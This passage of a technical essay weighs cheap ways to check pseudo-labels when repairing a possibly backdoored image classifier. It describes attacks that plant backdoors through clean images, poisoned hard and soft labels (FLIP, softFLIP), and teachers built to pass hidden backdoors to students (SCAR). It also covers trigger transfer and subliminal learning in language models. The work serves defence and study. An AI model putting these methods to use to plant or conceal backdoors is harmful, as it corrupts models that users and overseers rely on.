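
A defender who doesn't want to label 2,500 images could still label 200 of them, chosen at random, and compare the results with the pseudo-labels. Suppose the two agree on 186 images, or 93%. With $\hat{p}$ for that share, $n$ for the sample size and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval for the accuracy of the pseudo-labels is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

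which gives about 89 to 96%. This takes 8% of the work of labelling the whole set and would expose a model that is much less accurate than its supplier claims.

The overall accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes are. A model that is right on 99% of the images in nine classes but on only 40% of birds has an accuracy of 93.1%, so the sample would probably contain about 14 disagreements, the same number as if the mistakes were spread evenly. The defender can find this problem by counting the disagreements in each class in the same sample. It should include about 20 birds, and if 12 of them have the wrong label, the interval for accuracy on birds is roughly 22 to 61%, far below the other classes. Counting is less useful for a smaller group, such as frogs photographed in the dark. If they make up 1% of the images, the sample will contain about two.

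A few consistent errors are also easy to miss. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, I-BAU lost most of its effect when 8 of 1,000 images were poisoned, which corresponds to 20 in 2,500. The probability that a random sample of 200 contains none of the 20 is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{200}{2500}\right)^{20} \approx 19\%$$

Reducing this to 5% takes a sample of about 350. Even then, the annotator would typically see only two or three of the errors among about two dozen ordinary ones, and might not notice what those few have in common.

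### Ordinary images that activate the backdoor

The defender can also collect images that seem trigger-free and still end up with the trigger in the defence set. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who is hired to label training images and cannot change the images. The attacker picks a feature that some images already have and labels all of those images as the target class. For example, if the attacker labels every photograph taken on a cloudy day "bird", the model may learn to classify images with clouds as "bird".

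The paper's actual trigger is less visible than clouds. An image has the trigger when a weighted sum of the pixel values in one corner is above a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the training images exceeds it. Some new images will then activate the backdoor without any changes, and the attacker can slightly alter others so that they do too. The paper measures the two cases separately, as "natural" and "manual" attack success rates.

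This undermines the advice to take new photographs. If 2% of ordinary images have the feature, about 50 of the defender's 2,500 will have it, and about 45 of those won't show a bird. With a working backdoor, the model would label most of those 45 "bird", and training on these labels would reinforce the backdoor, as with patched images.

A hand check of 200 images would include only three or four of the 45. Counting the predicted classes works better if the defender knows how common each class should be. In a random sample of 2,500 images from ten equally common classes, the number of birds has a standard deviation of

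$$\sqrt{2500 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 15$$

so 45 extra "birds" would be three standard deviations above the expected 250. This check needs no labels at all. However, it would miss a feature found in 0.5% of images, and it doesn't work for a collection whose class proportions nobody knows. A high count could also have an innocent cause, such as a model that tends to mistake aeroplanes for birds.

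### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

In a clean-image attack, the trigger is present in the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes an attack called FLIP that changes the labels of clean images to plant a backdoor, even though the trigger does not appear in the new model's training data.

FLIP uses an ordinary backdoored model to choose wrong labels for clean images. It searches for labels that would change a new model's weights in nearly the same way as triggered images changed the backdoored model's weights. One wrong label has little effect, but the gradients from many can add up to a gradient close to the one from triggered images.

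On CIFAR-10, Jha and colleagues used FLIP to change 1,000 of the 50,000 labels, or 2%. A model trained on these labels classified 99.4% of trucks with a faint wave pattern as deer, while its ACC fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. Changing 1,000 labels without FLIP's search gave an ASR of only 16.2%, so the attack's success depends heavily on which labels are changed. A model that is 93% accurate would mislabel about 3,500 of 50,000 images, more than three times as many as FLIP changed, so an ordinary error rate is no evidence that the labels are safe.

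The attack has limits. With a trigger of three altered pixels, 1,000 changed labels gave an ASR of only 21.2%. The attacker also needs to know the images. For the wave pattern, the ASR was 85.5% when the attacker had access to 60% of the user's training set, but 15.7% with access to 20%. This should help a defender who uses private photographs. Pseudo-labelling also makes the attack harder, because the suspect model would have to give harmful labels to images the attacker has never seen. Jha and colleagues did not test this, since they supplied the labels directly and trained most of their models from scratch. They tested filters that remove suspicious training examples, but no method that purifies a trained model.

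FLIP's wrong labels are also concentrated, although the method doesn't require it. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels in one set were on trucks. As a result, 26% of the truck labels were wrong, compared with 3% of all labels. A hand check of 200 images would include about five mislabelled trucks and one other changed label. This pattern should stand out if the remaining labels come from careful annotators, but it would be harder to see among a suspect model's ordinary mistakes.

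### Hiding the backdoor in correct answers

With soft labels, the attacker doesn't need any wrong answers. Jha and colleagues' soft-label version, softFLIP, mixes the correct label with a corrupted list of probabilities:

$$q = \alpha\, e_y + (1-\alpha)\, r$$

Here $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, $r$ is the corrupted list, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $e_y$. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, the true class has a probability of at least 0.6 on every image, so it is always the most probable class. A ResNet-18 trained on these labels still had an ASR of 95.6% and an ACC of 93.25%. The ASR was 86.1% at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 33.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

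An annotator who compared 200 of these labels with the images would find that they all match, because the hand check covers only the top class and here the other probabilities carry the backdoor.

If the defender keeps only the top class, the formula implies that every label with $\alpha$ above 0.5 becomes the true label and the hidden information disappears. These hard labels lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which seems acceptable for a defender who suspects this kind of attack. They would not help against FLIP, because its labels are already hard.

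In softFLIP, as in FLIP, the attacker chose each label for a known image. The result shows that soft labels can carry a backdoor, but not what labels a trained model would produce. An ordinary backdoored model evidently doesn't produce such labels by accident. Jha and colleagues distilled a backdoored model with an ASR of 99.9% into a new student on clean images, and the student's ASR was 0.20%.

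### Models built to pass on a backdoor

Other attackers do build the backdoor into a teacher's outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues credit *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) with the first backdoor designed to survive distillation. In that attack, the attacker trains the teacher together with a stand-in student, which shows whether the backdoor passes to the student.

*INK* (2023) uses a natural trigger instead, and describes the backdoored teacher as "a poisoned labeler". It tested students with the same network and data as the teacher, a different network, a different dataset, and a similar dataset. Backdoors from four ordinary attacks mostly failed to transfer to the students, whereas the attack success rate for INK's students was similar to or higher than the teacher's.

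The most troubling design for a defender is SCAR, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, call a distillation-conditional attack. The teacher classifies even triggered images correctly, and the backdoor becomes active only in the student:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{teacher}}(\Phi(x)) = y \qquad\text{but}\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{student}}(\Phi(x)) = t$$

The attacker again trains the teacher against a simulated student. Chen and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of taking a teacher with a distillation-resistant backdoor and fine-tuning it just enough to hide the backdoor. This often failed to produce a backdoor in the student, probably because the fine-tuning did not account for how distillation would change the student. They report that SCAR works across several datasets, networks and distillation methods, and that it resists existing backdoor detectors.

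The simulated student in SCAR learns from both true labels and the teacher's outputs, so adding correct labels to distillation does not necessarily make it safe. A defender would have to stop using the teacher's outputs or check the student afterwards.

The suspect model may have no active backdoor to find, and distillation, the intended repair, could activate one. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the student even when the teacher has passed every check. A defender could run a trigger search such as Neural Cleanse on the student. This takes computing time but no true labels, and it would help only if the search can find the kind of trigger the attacker used.

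Evaluations of this kind of attack also need to check that it really plants a backdoor. An optimised trigger may mislead even models with no backdoor, as an adversarial perturbation does, so the student's ASR could be high whatever the teacher passed on. *BackWeak* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by requiring a weak trigger, one that has almost no effect on a clean model. A fair test would compare the student's ASR with that of a student distilled from a clean teacher, using the same triggered images.

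These attacks target distillation into a separate student, whereas Pang and colleagues' student keeps about 80% of the suspect model's weights. That could make the attack easier, since the student already contains much of what the attacker wants it to learn. But the random weights and the small defence set might also disrupt an attack designed for a different kind of student. Testing SCAR against Pang and colleagues' method would help show which effect is stronger.

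The problem remains even if the defender collects no images. In data-free distillation, the student learns from generated inputs instead of real ones. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and Wu, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a poisoned teacher can still pass on its backdoor this way.

### Text that looks harmless

Backdoors in language models also tend not to survive distillation unless the attacker plans for it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing attacks largely fail to reach the student when the distillation data is harmless, because their triggers are made of words or word pieces that rarely occur in ordinary text. The student therefore learns almost nothing about how the teacher responds to them.

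The paper's own attack, T-MTB, builds its trigger from several common pieces. The separate pieces appear in the distillation data even though the full combination rarely does, and the teacher's probabilities around those pieces are enough to pass on the backdoor. A filter that looked for the complete trigger would find little to remove. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) is closer to the image attacks, using a stand-in student to choose trigger words that will survive distillation.

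A teacher's text can also influence a student's behaviour when the text seems unrelated to that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known example, a language model instructed to like owls wrote lists of random numbers, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

The forum post *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* tests this with a backdoored teacher. The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, trained to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Copies of the original model were then fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to prompts without that word, after every answer that mentioned mangoes, owls or related words had been removed.

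The students named the owl as their favourite animal more often than students of a normal teacher did, but "mango" had no special effect. They had picked up the preference from ordinary answers, and it no longer depended on the trigger. This is weak evidence, because the test was small and informal, and some of the teacher's discarded answers explicitly mentioned owls. If the effect is real, a low ASR after training on a model's own answers could be misleading, since the unwanted behaviour might now appear on ordinary prompts. Comparing the student's behaviour with and without the trigger would not reveal this. The defender would need a clean model for comparison, which was available in this experiment. The experiment used plain fine-tuning of a clean model, so it doesn't show what would happen in a repair that starts from the backdoored one.

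### Getting labels from another model

A defender can avoid many of these problems by taking the labels from a model that the attacker did not influence. For everyday photographs, this could be a vision-language model, which is trained on images and their captions and can choose the class name that best fits a picture without labelled examples from the defender.

The second model will make mistakes of its own, but there is no reason for them to favour the attacker's target. Suppose the suspect model is right on 93% of images and the independent model on 95%, and that their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the classes. They would disagree on about

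$$1 - \left(0.93 \times 0.95 + \frac{0.07 \times 0.05}{9}\right) \approx 11.6\%$$

of the images, or 290 in 2,500. If a person labelled only those, about one wrong label would remain in the whole set. Real models tend to find the same images difficult, so more shared mistakes would get through.

This comparison also exposes some of the attacks. If clouds make the suspect model predict "bird", an independent model should disagree on most of the cloudy frogs, and the annotator would see them together. The comparison would not expose softFLIP, because both models would give the same top class. Against that attack, the defender would have to use hard labels or the second model's probabilities.

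On familiar subjects, the independent model may label images more accurately than the suspect model. DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, can classify a CIFAR-10 image by finding the most similar labelled images. Dey and Islam give its accuracy as 96.3%, compared with 92.76% for Pang and colleagues' patch-backdoored models. This method needs some labelled images, but a vision-language model does not. Better labels would also correct some of the suspect model's mistakes, giving fine-tuning more to change. For medical scans or industrial parts, a general model may have learned much less than the suspect model, so its labels could be worse.

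An attacker can still plant a backdoor through untrusted images when an independent model labels them. Ma and colleagues altered images until a clean teacher assigned them to the target class, then added a patch. The student learned the backdoor even though the teacher never had it, and the attack still worked when they altered only 10% of the images in the source class. Zeng and colleagues did not run this experiment when they tested their filter.

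### Auditing the labels without an annotator

The defender can use another model's internal features, rather than its predicted labels, to look for labels that seem out of place. Dey and Islam tested this on FLIP's labels. One of their audits finds the $k$ images most similar to each image and computes a score $d$, the share of those $k$ with a different label. With $k = 20$, a picture of a dog labelled "cat" would score 0.85 if 17 of the similar pictures were labelled "dog" and the other three "cat".

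The audit's result depends heavily on which model supplies the features used to measure similarity. For dogs relabelled as cats, the AUC was 54.6% with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, barely better than guessing, and 96.7% with DINOv2's features. The poisoned model had learned to give the mislabelled dogs features similar to those of cats. With the same network trained on correct labels, the AUC was 99.5%, so the network design did not cause the low score.

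A defender who checks pseudo-labels with the suspect model's own features can miss errors. Those features produced the labels, so the two will tend to agree even where both are wrong.

Dey and Islam's most effective audit compares each image with the average features of every class. They deleted the images that fitted another class better and trained a new model on the rest. The next table compares this audit with SPECTRE, the filter that Jha and colleagues recommend. SPECTRE searches the poisoned model's features for outliers. Each cell gives the ASR, then the ACC.

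| Changed labels | No audit | SPECTRE | Audit with DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly trucks, to "deer" | 99.73% / 89.47% | 0.97% / 90.94% | 0.20% / 92.23% |
| Mostly dogs, to "cat" | 94.67% / 89.33% | 51.30% / 89.12% | 24.30% / 91.88% |
| Images deleted | 0 | 10,000 | 2,981 (trucks), 2,728 (dogs) |

The audit nearly eliminated the attack on trucks but left about a quarter of it for dogs, and the results for two other pairs of similar classes were about the same. Some of the remaining 24.30% is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. Part of the difficulty is that some dogs resemble cats in DINOv2's features. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs that could be labelled "cat" without conflicting with most of their neighbours' labels, but no trucks that could be labelled "deer" in the same way.

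A good detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit on the dogs (95.9% against 95.1%). But with the same number of images deleted, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average audit. An attacker who knows the audit can also avoid it. When the attacker chose labels to evade the class-average audit, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour audit found 58.5%.

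The method would need more testing before anyone relied on it for pseudo-labels. Dey and Islam used one dataset and one network, and they did not test distillation or soft labels. Their attacker also left most of each class correctly labelled. A suspect model often gives similar images the same wrong label, so a misclassified bird's neighbours may all be misclassified too, and $d$ would be low. The audit should therefore work best on isolated mistakes and worst when the model gets a whole class wrong. Checking a few images by hand in each class catches these whole-class errors.

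### What the checks cost

The table gives the human work for a defence set of 2,500 images. The figure for the second model uses the accuracies assumed above. The audit time comes from scaling down Dey and Islam's measurement of 278 seconds for 50,000 images.

| Check or precaution | Images to label by hand | Share of full labelling | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, with errors counted by class | 200 | 8% | None |
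| Sample with a 95% chance of including one of 20 rare errors | 350 | 14% | None |
| Count of predicted classes | 0 | 0% | Requires known class proportions |
| Hard labels instead of soft | 0 | 0% | About one point of accuracy |
| Second model, with disagreements labelled by hand | About 290 | 12% | Running the second model |
| Audit with independent features | 0 | 0% | About 14 seconds of computing, plus any images deleted |
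| Trigger search on the repaired model | 0 | 0% | Computing time |

A careful defender might combine the random sample with the second model. About 23 images would be in both groups, leaving about 467 to label, or 19% of the set. That is close to the 500 correctly labelled images at the low end of the range Pang and colleagues give for earlier defences on CIFAR-10. The defender could therefore consider running a labelled defence on those images alone, although many of them would be unusually difficult.
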